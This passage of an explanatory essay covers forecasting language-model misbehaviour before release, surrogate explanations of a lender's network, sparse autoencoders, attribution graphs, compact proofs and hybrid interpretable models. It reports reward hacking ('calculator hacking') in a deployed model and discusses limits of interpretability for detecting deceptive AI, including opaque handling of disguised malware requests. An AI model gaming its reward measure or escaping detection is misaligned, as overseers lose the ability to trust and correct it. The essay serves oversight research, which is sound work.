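The best check against real use is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took past ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and measured how often the replies were bad. After release, they compared these rates with the real ones. Across 60 comparisons, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (gaming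 the measure that scores a model). The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

That record is good, but much of it may reflect how little changed between models. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as in the previous model. In the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts were closer than that assumption in 8. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real system, such as tools that behaved differently, and less to changes in what users asked. If they are right, better engineering could remove many of these errors.

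Replaying conversations can miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues could expect to detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if its rate was at least about 0.003%. A failure just below that rate could still occur nearly 30,000 times in a billion replies. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses a method designed for rarer events and finds that the estimated probabilities vary substantially with the model and the prompts. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that one estimator's overestimates are largest for the rarest events, while other estimates fall to zero.

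A company can reasonably use such forecasts to decide where to look harder before release. They are a much weaker reason to stop looking, because a forecast that is too low looks the same as an accurate forecast of low risk.

### When the unexplained remainder is noise

The lender could object that nothing so far shows that its 4,000 mismatches do any harm. If the cut-off is an 85% chance of repayment, the network might estimate an applicant's chance at 84.9% and the tree at 85.1%. They would then produce opposite decisions on her loan, even though their estimates differ by only 0.2 percentage points. If most of the mismatches are like this, the unexplained remainder is mostly noise around the cut-off, and a longer explanation would add detail without revealing anything important.

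This is quite plausible, and the lender can test it most simply by checking whether the network's scores for the mismatched applicants are close to the cut-off. A mismatch on someone the network scores at 40% needs another explanation.

The lender can also train several trees on different random samples of applications. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three sources of error in a learned model: the chosen type of model may be unable to match the target closely enough, the training data are only a sample, and the training procedure may find a poor solution. If each tree disagrees with the network about different applicants, the second and third sources are probably responsible. If they all disagree with it about the same applicants, the network is probably doing something that trees of that size can't express, and the lender should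 find out what those applicants have in common.

For a comparison between groups, the direction of the errors matters more than their number. Write 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, and let $e(x) = g(x) - f(x)$ be the tree's error on applicant $x$. A theorem in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* then says, for groups $A$ and $B$,

$$\text{gap}(g) - \text{gap}(f) = \bar{e}_A - \bar{e}_B,$$

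where the gap is the difference between the two groups' approval rates and $\bar{e}$ is the average error in a group. Suppose that the under-25s have 2,000 mismatches, and that the tree wrongly approves 1,000 of them and wrongly refuses the other 1,000. Suppose the errors among everyone else balance too. The tree then gives exactly the right approval rate for each group, even though it is wrong about 40% of the younger one. An auditor with that one question could ignore the mismatches, much as a targeted explanation ignores whatever doesn't bear on its concern.

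The lender needs all of these checks because each can miss something. Mismatches can be balanced between young and old applicants but not between women and men. They can also look random in every test and still include a few dozen unjustified refusals, which is consistent with the rule of three. The argument that mismatches are just noise is weakest where a single failure could do more harm than all the ordinary ones together, because a check on ordinary cases would probably not include that failure.

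Errors that cancel out in an average still affect the people concerned. The network refused 1,000 under-25s whom the tree would have approved. Some of them may have been so close to the cut-off that either answer was defensible, but each still went without a loan.

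## How much of a language model current methods can explain

The lender could list its 4,000 mismatches because its network has only two possible answers. A language model that writes to customers can produce almost any text, so staff can't imitate it with a small tree. Researchers instead study the activity inside the model, and they can measure how much of that activity their explanations leave out.

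A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for each possible next token. Each layer represents each token as a list of numbers, its *activations*, often thousands of entries long. Most entries respond to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is that the model represents more concepts than the list has entries, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

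### How a sparse autoencoder works

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) tries to undo this mixing. It rewrites the activations as a combination of a few *features* from a dictionary of thousands or millions, and ideally each feature stands for one concept. Let $x$ be the activations for one token. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, give the general form as

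$$h = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,h + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Training sets the numbers in $W$ and $b$. The list $h$ holds the strength of every feature, and the function $\sigma$ sets the weak ones to zero. Each feature has its own pattern of activations, and the sum of the active patterns gives the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. For a common kind of SAE, training minimises the average over many tokens of

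$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_0.$$

Here $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$ is the reconstruction error and $\lVert h \rVert_0$ is the number of active features, so $\lambda$ is the penalty for each additional active feature. Without this penalty, the SAE could use a huge number of features at once to reconstruct the activations, and nobody could interpret the result. Some SAEs have no penalty and instead keep only the $k$ strongest features.

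The penalty also affects which concepts an SAE leaves out. If the penalty $\lambda$ is 0.5 per active feature and a feature would reduce the squared error for some token by 0.3, the total loss is lower with the feature off. An SAE therefore tends to drop concepts that make little difference to the activations, even if they make a large difference to the model's output.

Training finds features but doesn't name them, so a researcher or another language model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a label for it. The label can be wrong even when the reconstruction is excellent.

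### Two scores, and how they can hide a lost behaviour

One common score is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. In the notation of O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, it is

$$1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}(x - \hat{x})}{\operatorname{Var}(x)}.$$

The other score depends on the model's predictions. Researchers put $\hat{x}$ into the running model in place of $x$ and measure the rise in its *loss*, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. They compare this with the rise when they replace the activations with zeros:

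$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}.$$

Suppose the loss is 2.0 normally, 10.0 with one layer's activations set to zero, and 2.4 with the SAE's reconstruction in their place. The SAE then recovers 95% of the loss, but the rise of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token about a third less probability than before. The 95% figure is generous because it is measured against the model with zeroed activations, which barely works as a language model. O'Neill and colleagues cite a more informative comparison from earlier work, in which GPT-4 was run with the reconstruction of an SAE with 16 million features. Its loss was as high as that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

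Both scores are averages over ordinary text, so they may barely change even if a rare behaviour disappears. Suppose the lender's model should refuse to close an account without proof of identity, and that this refusal depends on one token in 10,000. If the SAE omits whatever produces the refusal, the loss on those tokens might rise by 5, making the right token about 150 times less likely. The average loss would rise by only 0.0005, and the score would fall from 95% to 94.99%.

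Studies have found such gaps. O'Neill and colleagues report a finding that SAEs trained on general text had no features for refusing requests, while SAEs trained on chat conversations did. They also describe a study in which Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but its largest SAE, with 34 million features, had features for only about 60% of them. When a feature is missing, several other features together might still carry the information into the reconstruction, but someone who searches the dictionary for the concept won't find it.

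### What the leftover error consists of

Engels and colleagues asked whether the error $x - \hat{x}$ has structure. They ran two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B on 300 passages and collected about 247,000 lists of activations. They used 150,000 of these to fit a linear formula that predicts the error from $x$, and tested it on the rest.

Engels and colleagues say that they could predict about half of the error itself, and over 90% of its size, in this way. Depending on the SAE, the formula accounted for between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error and between 70% and 95% of the variation in its size.

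The formula predicts the error but doesn't explain it, because it is a table with millions of entries and nobody has said what they mean. Still, being able to predict the error suggests what the SAE is missing. If the model represents a concept as a fixed pattern of activations and the SAE has no feature for it, that pattern will appear in the error, where a linear formula can detect it. An SAE with more features might then learn the concept.

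In the middle layers, the part that the formula can't predict stayed roughly constant as the SAEs grew, provided that the number of active features stayed fixed. For example, a small SAE might miss 30% of the variation, of which 18 points are linearly predictable and 12 are not. A larger one might miss 20%, of which 8 points are linearly predictable and 12 are still not. If that pattern continues, a bigger SAE alone will never remove the last 12 points. In some other layers, the unpredictable part shrank a little.

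The nonlinear part of the error seems to matter as much as the rest. When Engels and colleagues added each part of the error back into the running model, each reduced the loss roughly in proportion to its size. They also trained new SAEs on the two parts. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variation unexplained, compared with 54% for the other, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. A better method of choosing the active features reduced the total error slightly but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

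Larger SAEs also made their biggest errors on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones, so an auditor may not be able to explain a passage that one SAE handles badly by switching to a larger one.

O'Neill and colleagues at the company Parsed later showed that SAEs explain more when they are trained on a narrower subject. They trained SAEs on medical questions and answers and compared them with general SAEs for the same Gemma 2 models. The medical SAEs explained 15–20% more of the variation and had features for specific matters such as glandular fever, where a general SAE had features for words like "often". The remaining error was smaller, but a larger share of it was nonlinear. The evidence doesn't establish their conclusion that an SAE of reasonable size can learn every feature its subject requires, because the part of the error that Engels and colleagues found hardest to remove is still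 there.

Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same data from different random starting points learn substantially different features, which is evidence against treating either one's dictionary as a record of what is in the model. Each dictionary may still be a useful description, but an organisation that reports the features it found should also report whether they reappear in a second training run.

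### Tracing one answer through the model

A dictionary of features doesn't show how the model gets from a question to an answer. To trace the steps, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic built a *replacement model* in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). A language model has attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process the information at each token. The replacement model keeps the attention layers, but in place of the MLPs it has features trained to imitate the MLPs' outputs.

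The best replacement model for a small 18-layer model, when run on its own, chose the same next token as the original for only 50% of the test prompts. This test was harder than average because it included only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. The features' reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the small model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024.

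To study a particular prompt, the researchers add the missing part back. If $y^{\ell}$ is the true output of the MLP in layer $\ell$ and $a^{k}$ lists the strengths of the features in layer $k$, then

$$y^{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W^{k \to \ell} a^{k} + e^{\ell},$$

where $e^{\ell}$ is whatever makes the two sides equal. The result is an *attribution graph*. It has a node for each active feature, each word of the prompt, each likely answer and each error $e^{\ell}$ at each token. Lines between the nodes show how much each contributes to the next. An error node has lines going out but none coming in, because nobody knows what produced it.

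With the errors included, the replacement model always gives the same answer as the original to the prompt in question. Its fidelity is 100% only because the researchers have added in the difference between the two models. Unlike the lender's tree, however, the graph shows how much of the answer depends on these errors, which nobody understands.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses Texas as an intermediate step, because the test changed the original model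 and not only its replacement.

### How complete the graphs are

To measure how much of an answer a graph explains, Ameisen and colleagues record what share of each node's input comes from each other node in a table $A$. Adding up the influence along paths of every length gives

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

A graph's *replacement score* is the share of the influence on the answer that traces back to the words of the prompt rather than to an error node. The *completeness score* also counts partly explained steps. In one example, the scores were 0.61 and 0.80. The replacement score is lower because errors compound along a chain of steps. If a fifth of every node's input came from errors, only 64% of the influence would trace back two steps without reaching an error node, and 51% would trace back three.

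Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of lines, so the researchers remove the less important nodes before they read it. They give these figures for one prompt, about an acronym:

| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (the default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The diagrams in the published case studies are simpler still, because people have grouped the remaining nodes by hand. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score these final diagrams, which often leave out dull but necessary parts of the process.

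Newer figures are similar. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes software that automates the grouping, and reports average scores of 0.83 for completeness and 0.54 for replacement over five prompts. The evidence covers only short factual prompts to a small model, Gemma-2-2B, according to a forum post about the same work, *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*. Grouping by hand can take an experienced person about two hours per prompt. If the lender's model had written to 100,000 applicants, explaining one prompt for each at that rate would take 200,000 hours, about a year's work for a hundred people.

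People may learn little from a graph that scores well. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call the published cases a biased sample and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate is informal and covers only prompts that one group of experts chose to study in one model. The share could be quite different for a customer's letter or for the larger models now in use.

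### Where the graphs fail

Some of the gaps are in cases where an auditor would most want an explanation. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a request for malware, with the words disguised by odd spelling and capital letters, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led to the refusal. They attribute this to how unusual the prompt was. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, another forum post, also finds that error nodes often carry a substantial share of the influence on complex, rare or unfamiliar prompts, which are the kind a deliberate attacker would use.

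The graphs also take the pattern of attention as given. When the researchers asked the model a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, the graph traced the answer "B" mainly to a feature for text that follows "(b)". It didn't show how the model picked out 1945. The researchers then found three features that seem to mark the correct option, but they could only guess how the model gets from those features to its answer. Later methods trace some of what determines attention.

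Inactive features can matter too. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that lead it to say it can't answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model invented a fact, someone would have to notice that the "can't answer" features were off, but by default the graphs show only active features.

Labels can be wrong even where the graph is complete. When Ameisen and colleagues studied addition, where they could check every case, they found that they had mislabelled features. They had labelled one as responding to any sum ending in 5, when it responds to adding numbers ending in 6 and 9. They also found no feature that was active in all twelve prompts they wrote for the model to complete with "during", though they had expected one for saying that word. An explanation of one answer may therefore not apply to the same answer in another sentence.

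Finally, the replacement model may reach its result in a different way from the original. The researchers tested this by changing features in both models and comparing the effects. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later but diverged considerably over further layers. The tests of particular explanations were also fairly forgiving, because the researchers usually changed whole groups of features at once and used the layer at which the effect was largest.

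### Proving something about the whole model

All of this evidence comes from samples of text. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) ask whether understanding a model could support a proof that covers every input. They trained 151 tiny language models, each with one attention layer and no MLPs, to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average.

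There are $64^4$ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, so it is possible to prove a model's accuracy by trying them all. For a model of useful size, that would be hopeless. A shorter proof has to calculate a number $C(M)$ from the model's weights and show that

$$C(M) \le \text{accuracy}(M)$$

for every model $M$ of this kind. Wherever the proof relies on a simplified account of the model, it must assume that the parts left out do as much damage as they possibly could.

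The researchers found that these models give a number about 3.4 times as much attention for each step up in its value, then copy the number that gets the most attention. Even part of this account makes the proof far shorter. For example, because the order of the numbers hardly matters, the proof only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers and allow for the worst order.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy guaranteed | Unexplained dimensions |
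|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | $2^{47}$ (141 trillion) | 99.92% | $2^{30}$ |
| Use the separate paths through the model | $2^{25}$ (34 million) | 95.3% | $2^{14}$ |
| Also use the preference for larger numbers | $2^{21}$ (2 million) | 70.2% | $2^{13}$ |
| Also simplify two of the paths | $2^{21}$ (2 million) | 61.0% | $2^{13}$ |

The last column shows how many numbers someone would still need to describe the model's behaviour fully if the explanation were correct. This is one of the few direct measures of how much of a model remains unexplained, and it falls as the proofs get shorter.

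The guarantees fall too, even though the models are exactly as accurate as before, because the account isn't quite true of them. Proofs of the same length guaranteed higher accuracy when the preference for larger numbers dominated a model's attention more completely. One short proof that used a cruder bound on the leftover parts guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003%.

Gross and colleagues consider the main obstacle to be what they call structureless errors, which are leftover errors in which nobody can find a pattern. Suppose 100 parts of a model each add an error of one unit, up or down. If the directions are random, the errors mostly cancel and the total is typically about 10. A proof can't assume they cancel without an explanation of why, so it has to allow for a total of 100. In a real network the parts also multiply one another, which makes the worst case grow faster. When the researchers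 simplified each of the matrices that determine attention separately, the bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof guaranteed nothing.

They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. If so, large models may work reliably for reasons that nobody can turn into a compact proof, and developers would have to settle for arguments about what typically happens. A proof also needs an exact definition of a right answer, and nobody has a definition of a fair or harmless letter to a customer that is as exact as "the largest of four numbers".

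### Whether anyone should rely on these methods

In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on the urgency of interpretability. *Tracing Thought in Language Models* quotes him as saying that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", a remark that applies to the models Anthropic sells. He considers this lack of understanding almost unprecedented in the history of technology, and he wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027.

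*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability research is necessary because tests of behaviour can't fully establish whether a model has the goals its developers intended, or rule out a hidden ability to deceive. But it also describes growing concern that the field has had little practical effect. Much of the research uses small models and simplified tasks. In one comparison, instructing or retraining a model often changed its behaviour more effectively than methods based on its internal features.

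Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in a May 2025 post, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, that neither interpretability nor tests of behaviour are likely to provide a highly reliable safeguard, but that interpretability is worth having as one of several layers of defence. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026 also notes the lack of quantified guarantees.

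These views conflict less than they seem to, because interpretability could be necessary for strong assurance, as Orgad and colleagues believe, without being enough for it. The evidence so far supports Nanda's view of present methods. The graphs leave large errors on unusual prompts, and the proofs' guarantees become much weaker even for a model that only compares four numbers. These results don't show that Amodei's goal is unattainable, since it concerns better methods, but a company can't use the hope of such methods as evidence about a model it is releasing now.

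Partial methods are much better at showing that something is present than that it is absent. If an auditor finds a feature that responds to applicants' ethnicity, and suppressing it changes the model's recommendations, she has strong evidence of a problem, however much else remains unexplained. If she finds no such feature, the SAE may have missed it, someone may have mislabelled it, or its effect may pass through the error nodes.

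Companies have begun to use the methods in this way. Orgad and colleagues count Anthropic's 2025 analysis of internal activations during a safety audit of Claude among the best-supported practical uses. Such an analysis adds to the evidence before a release, but carrying one out doesn't show that it affected the decision to release. To show that, the company would also have to say what finding would have delayed the release.

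Outsiders can seldom repeat such an analysis, because most methods need access to a model's weights and activations. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for making attribution graphs, but the software works on models whose weights are public. To check a company's claims about a private model, a regulator would need both access to the model and staff who could interpret the results.

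She would also have to be careful with a clean result. Suppose her staff trace 400 prompts, get an informative graph for 100 of them (in line with the estimate of a quarter), and find the mechanism she is worried about in none of the 100. Ordinary prompts are easier to trace than strange ones, so the 100 are not a random sample, and she can't use the rule of three to conclude that the mechanism operates in at most about 3% of prompts. It could operate in all of the other 300, and she should expect to find it there if only a disguised request sets it off.

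## Confining a model to the cases that are explained

An organisation that can't find every hidden mechanism in a model can still limit which decisions the model makes. A *hybrid model* combines a few readable rules with a black box. The rules decide every case they apply to, and the black box decides the rest.

Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, developed a way to train such models. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* reproduces one of their hybrids, which predicts whether a defendant in the COMPAS data will reoffend. It works through these steps in order:

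1. If the defendant is 30 or older and has no prior crimes, predict no.
2. If he is between 24 and 30 and has more than five prior crimes, predict yes.
3. If he is 30 or older and has one to three prior crimes, predict no.
4. In all other cases, use the prediction of a random forest, which is a large set of decision trees that vote.

A judge can follow the first three steps completely and the fourth hardly at all. Write $r$ for the rules, $\Omega$ for the cases they apply to and $b$ for the black box. The hybrid's output is then

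$$h(x) = \begin{cases} r(x) & \text{if } x \in \Omega, \\ b(x) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad \text{and} \qquad C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{I}(x_i \in \Omega)$$

is its *coverage*, the share of cases that the readable part decides. If a lender's rules decide 70,000 of its 100,000 applications, its coverage is 70%.

### Why people must be able to read how cases are passed on

In a related technique called learning to defer, a model learns which cases to hand to a human expert, and nobody needs to understand how it chooses. In a hybrid, choosing cases this way would defeat the purpose. Suppose the lender has a rule that approves anyone with an income above $50,000 and no missed payments, but an opaque program decides whether each applicant goes to the rules or the network. Two applicants both meet the rule. The program sends the first to the rules, which approve her, and the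 second to the network, which refuses her. The lender can't tell the second applicant why the rule didn't apply to her. The rule doesn't fully explain the first applicant's approval either, because her approval also depended on the program sending her to the rules.

Schwartz and colleagues therefore adopt a requirement from Frost and colleagues (2024) that an explanation be *sufficient*, meaning that any two people with the same explanation get the same decision. Frost and colleagues use a list of rules and pass on any case the rules don't cover. Schwartz and colleagues use a decision tree in which some end points give an answer and the others are marked "defer". In both designs, the readable part also determines which cases to pass on.

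A hybrid differs from a surrogate mainly because the rule that explains a covered decision also made that decision. The explanation therefore always matches the decision, even for applicants unlike any in the test data, whereas the lender's surrogate tree was wrong about 4,000 of the network's decisions. With a hybrid, the lender also knows exactly which decisions it can't explain.

A sufficient explanation doesn't always show an applicant what to change. Suppose a rule refuses her because her debts exceed half her income. If she pays down enough debt, that rule no longer applies, but the network may then decide her application and could refuse her too. The lender would have to run the hybrid on her altered application to find out.

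### What coverage costs in accuracy

Wang and Lin (2019), in *Hybrid Predictive Model*, built hybrids around existing black boxes. Their program searches for rules that make few errors, contain few conditions and cover many cases. It uses only the black box's outputs, so a lender could put readable rules in front of a model whose seller keeps its workings secret.

Schwartz and colleagues make the trade-off explicit. If $R$ is the hybrid's error rate and $U = 1 - C$ is the share of cases it passes on, they minimise

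$$R + \lambda U,$$

where $\lambda$ is the price of leaving a case unexplained. Suppose 1,000 applicants reach the same end point of a tree. The tree would misjudge 120 of them and the network 60, so passing them on avoids 60 errors. At $\lambda = 0.05$, leaving 1,000 people without a readable decision counts as much as 50 errors, so the tree defers. At $\lambda = 0.1$ it counts as much as 100 errors, so the tree decides these cases itself.

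Their simplest method grows an ordinary tree without considering the black box and then makes this comparison at each end point. They also tried an exact search for the best tree and a method that considers the black box while growing the tree. On 15 data sets, all the methods' average scores were within 0.6 percentage points of one another. They prove that if the ordinary tree is close to the best one and the black box is about equally accurate for all kinds of case, the simplest method's error rate can't exceed that of the best possible tree by much more than 12.5 percentage points at the same coverage. A lender could therefore start with standard software.

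The first two rows below come from Wang and Lin, and the others from Schwartz and colleagues' simplest method.

| What the model predicts | Accuracy of black box alone | Accuracy of hybrid | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether someone earns over $50,000 | 85.6% | 85.0% | 71.6% |
| Whether a young person will commit an offence | 90.4% | 90.6% | 80.0% |
| Whether a credit-card application will succeed | 84.1% | 84.5% | 78.3% |
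| Whether a loan applicant is a good risk | 74.7% | 73.7% | 75.7% |
| Whether an e-mail is spam | 94.7% | 90.9% | 53.7% |
| Whether an e-mail is spam | 94.7% | 83.0% | 79.8% |

In the first four rows, the hybrid loses at most one point while deciding over 70% of cases by readable rules. But in two of these rows, a fully readable model did just as well. An ordinary decision tree with fewer than 30 end points matched the hybrid's 85.0% on the income data, and a tree that never deferred matched its 73.7% on the loan data. Someone who accepts Rudin's rule would say that neither system should have used a black box. The case for a hybrid is stronger on the juvenile data, where the best of the small readable models reached only 88.6%.

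The spam results look much worse, but the method may not be the cause. In that experiment, the tree used only whether each measurement was above or below its median. When the researchers gave trees the original numbers and tuned their settings, average accuracy across a range of coverage levels was about 94%. Accuracy did fall steadily as coverage rose in other tasks. When Wang and Lin predicted whether drivers would accept a coupon, it fell from 77% for the best black box towards the 68% of the best readable model.

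A lender also needs to get the coverage it asks for. Ferry and colleagues reran two earlier methods, including Wang and Lin's rule-based one, and found that coverage varied with the random starting point. With the other method, someone who wanted at least 50% coverage on the COMPAS data would have had to accept about 75% in half of the runs. Ferry and colleagues' own program therefore rejects any list of rules that covers too few training cases. This guarantees coverage only on the training data, so the lender must still check it on new applicants. In their experiments, Frost and colleagues instead limited the loss of accuracy. They chose the largest model whose error was within half a point of the black box's and accepted whatever coverage it had.

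### Can partial coverage improve accuracy?

Ferry and colleagues argue that a hybrid can sometimes predict better than a black box alone. They illustrate this with a grid of 36 squares, each of which a model must label yes or no. A complex model can label the grid in $2^{36}$ ways. If a simpler model labels the middle 16 squares as four blocks, only 24 choices remain, which allows $2^{24}$ ways. Having fewer possible models lowers the risk of choosing one that fits the training data by accident.

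Covering too much has a cost as well, because it leaves the black box fewer cases to learn from. Suppose there are $|\mathcal{H}_s|$ simple models, $|\mathcal{H}_c|$ complex ones and $M$ training cases. Apart from two small corrections, Ferry and colleagues show that the chance of an error rate above $\varepsilon$ is at most

$$|\mathcal{H}_c|\big(C + (1-C)e^{-\varepsilon}\big)^M + |\mathcal{H}_s|\big((1-C) + Ce^{-\varepsilon}\big)^M.$$

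The first term, for the black box, grows with coverage, while the second, for the rules, shrinks. Their sum is therefore smallest at some intermediate coverage, which Ferry and colleagues call a sweet spot. This coverage is lower if the black box is more complex and higher if there are more data.

They warn that the result is mainly of theoretical interest. The bound is loose, and it assumes both that some hybrid makes no errors and that the developer already knows which cases the rules should handle. It also can't show that a hybrid beats a black box alone, because at zero coverage the full bound exceeds 1 and so doesn't limit a probability. And if there are more complex models than simple ones, the formula puts the best coverage below one half, whereas Wang and Lin got good results on the juvenile data at 80% coverage.

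Ferry and colleagues report that their hybrids matched a black box in practice and sometimes beat it, but the gains can be very small. In the juvenile study, the hybrid's 0.2-point advantage amounts to about two people in a test set of roughly 800. The evidence is much stronger that a hybrid's interpretable part can handle some cases with almost no loss of accuracy than that hybrids improve accuracy.

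### Who gets the readable decisions

All three rules in the COMPAS hybrid apply only to people aged 24 or over, so the random forest always makes the prediction for a 20-year-old defendant, whatever his record. Anyone can see this by reading the rules, but not from the overall coverage alone.

*When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* measures the problem by calculating coverage separately for each group and subtracting the lowest figure from the highest:

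$$\text{disparity} = \max_p C_p - \min_p C_p.$$

Suppose the lender's rules cover 1,500 of its 5,000 applicants under 25 and 68,500 of the other 95,000. The rules then cover 70% of all applicants, but 30% of the younger group and about 72% of the older one, a disparity of 42 points.

The researchers tested four ways of training hybrids on data about reoffending, income and employment. For each method, they trained about 10,000 models on resampled data and kept those that were nearly as accurate as the best at a similar level of coverage. The disparity came close to 100 percentage points in several settings, meaning the rules decided almost every case in one group and almost none in another. Disparities were usually largest when coverage was between 25% and 75%, because near 0% or 100% almost everyone is treated alike. With Wang and Lin's method on the COMPAS data, African-American defendants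 were generally less likely than other groups to get a readable decision.

Among equally accurate models at intermediate coverage, some people got a readable decision from about half of the models and a black-box decision from the other half. A lender would have trouble telling such an applicant why she didn't get a readable decision, except that it happened to deploy one model rather than another.

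To reduce the disparity between groups, the researchers changed Ferry and colleagues' program to reject any list of rules with a gap above five points on the training data. This greatly reduced the gaps on new data too. Accuracy fell slightly in some settings, rose slightly in others and barely changed in the rest, and the lists became only a little longer. Accuracy and length changed so little because there are many almost equally accurate lists to choose from. The change didn't make the treatment of individuals any less arbitrary.

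Equal coverage isn't always fair. The lender could close its coverage gap by sending more older applicants to the network, which would help nobody. A strict minimum for coverage limits this. Coverage also doesn't reflect what the rules decide. In Wang and Lin's income model, both rules predicted a low income, so every prediction of a high income came from the black box. Suppose the lender's rules covered 70,000 clear approvals and left all refusals to the network. Coverage would be 70% and could be equal between groups, but no refused applicant would get a readable decision. The lender should report coverage separately for refusals.

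### What to do with the remaining cases

The lender still has to deal with the 30,000 applications that its rules don't cover. These probably include most of the difficult ones, since the program assigns to the rules the cases they can decide roughly as well as the network.

The simplest option is to let the network decide and tell applicants that it did. The lender keeps the network's accuracy, but this doesn't tell refused applicants why they were refused, which American lenders must do. Wang and Lin suggest using a separate explanation tool for these cases, but its output may again not match the network's decisions. Mismatches could even be more frequent here. If all 4,000 of the surrogate's mismatches fell among these 30,000 applications, its fidelity there would be 87% instead of 96%. It is safer to tell applicants truthfully what would have changed the result.

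Human review can provide real reasons. Reviewing 30,000 applications at 15 minutes each would take 7,500 hours, about a year's work for four or five people. Much of that time would be wasted if the officers simply agreed with the network. Suppose the network is wrong about 3,000 of these applications and the officers follow its recommendation 99% of the time. They change at most 300 decisions, so at least 2,700 errors remain. Such decisions may still count as automated under the SCHUFA judgment.

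The lender can measure this deference by hiding the network's recommendation in a random half of the files. If officers refuse far more of the applicants the network would refuse when the recommendation is visible than when it is hidden, it is influencing their judgement. Officers should then at least record their own view before seeing the recommendation, as the apartment-pricing experiments suggest. The comparison may also show that officers working alone judge these applicants less accurately than the network does. The lender would then have to decide how much accuracy to give up in exchange for being able to state its reasons.

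The lender could sometimes ask a deferred applicant for more information. A tree makes this easier because its path shows which answers led to deferral. If an applicant was deferred because her income was unverified, a payslip might bring her under a rule. But rent records won't help unless the lender has rules that use them. Requests also cause delay, and some applicants will give up or be unwilling to share more private data. If the rules cover fewer young applicants, young applicants will face these problems more often.

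Finally, the lender could choose not to automate decisions in uncovered cases. The consequences depend on what happens by default. If a program that screens air passengers makes no decision about someone, she boards her flight, and the authorities accept a greater risk of missing a suspect. If a lender makes no decision, the applicant gets no loan, which to her is a refusal without reasons. The lender therefore needs staff who can decide these cases without the network, and it loses the network's help where that help may be most valuable.

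### Text, images and long tasks

Hybrids work best when each input is a fact people can understand, such as income or age, and free text is harder for them. Wang and Lin tried to predict which Yelp reviews of doctors readers would find useful. Their rules covered 64.9% of the reviews, but the hybrid was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. One rule marked a review as useful if it contained "age" but not "worth". A person who had to answer for that decision could check that the hybrid followed the rule, but would probably struggle to defend the rule itself.

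Wang and Lin say that their rules aren't designed for raw images, because a single pixel means nothing to a person. Schwartz and colleagues tried to solve this problem using photographs of 200 bird species. A neural network first estimated 112 features, such as bill colour, and a tree then used these to identify the bird or deferred to a second network. At 57% coverage, the hybrid was as accurate as an earlier system that used a neural network in place of the tree. But the path through the tree explains only the second stage. The first network may have misjudged the bill, and the researchers point out that the path can be wrong about a bird even when the tree names the right species. Nobody can fully follow how the system gets from photograph to answer, so its coverage is zero by a strict definition.

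The output is also a problem when a language model writes to customers. A readable rule can't cover a letter that the model composes freely, because no such rule produced the wording. But a rule can choose among a few fixed letters, and the bank can count how often one of them is enough.

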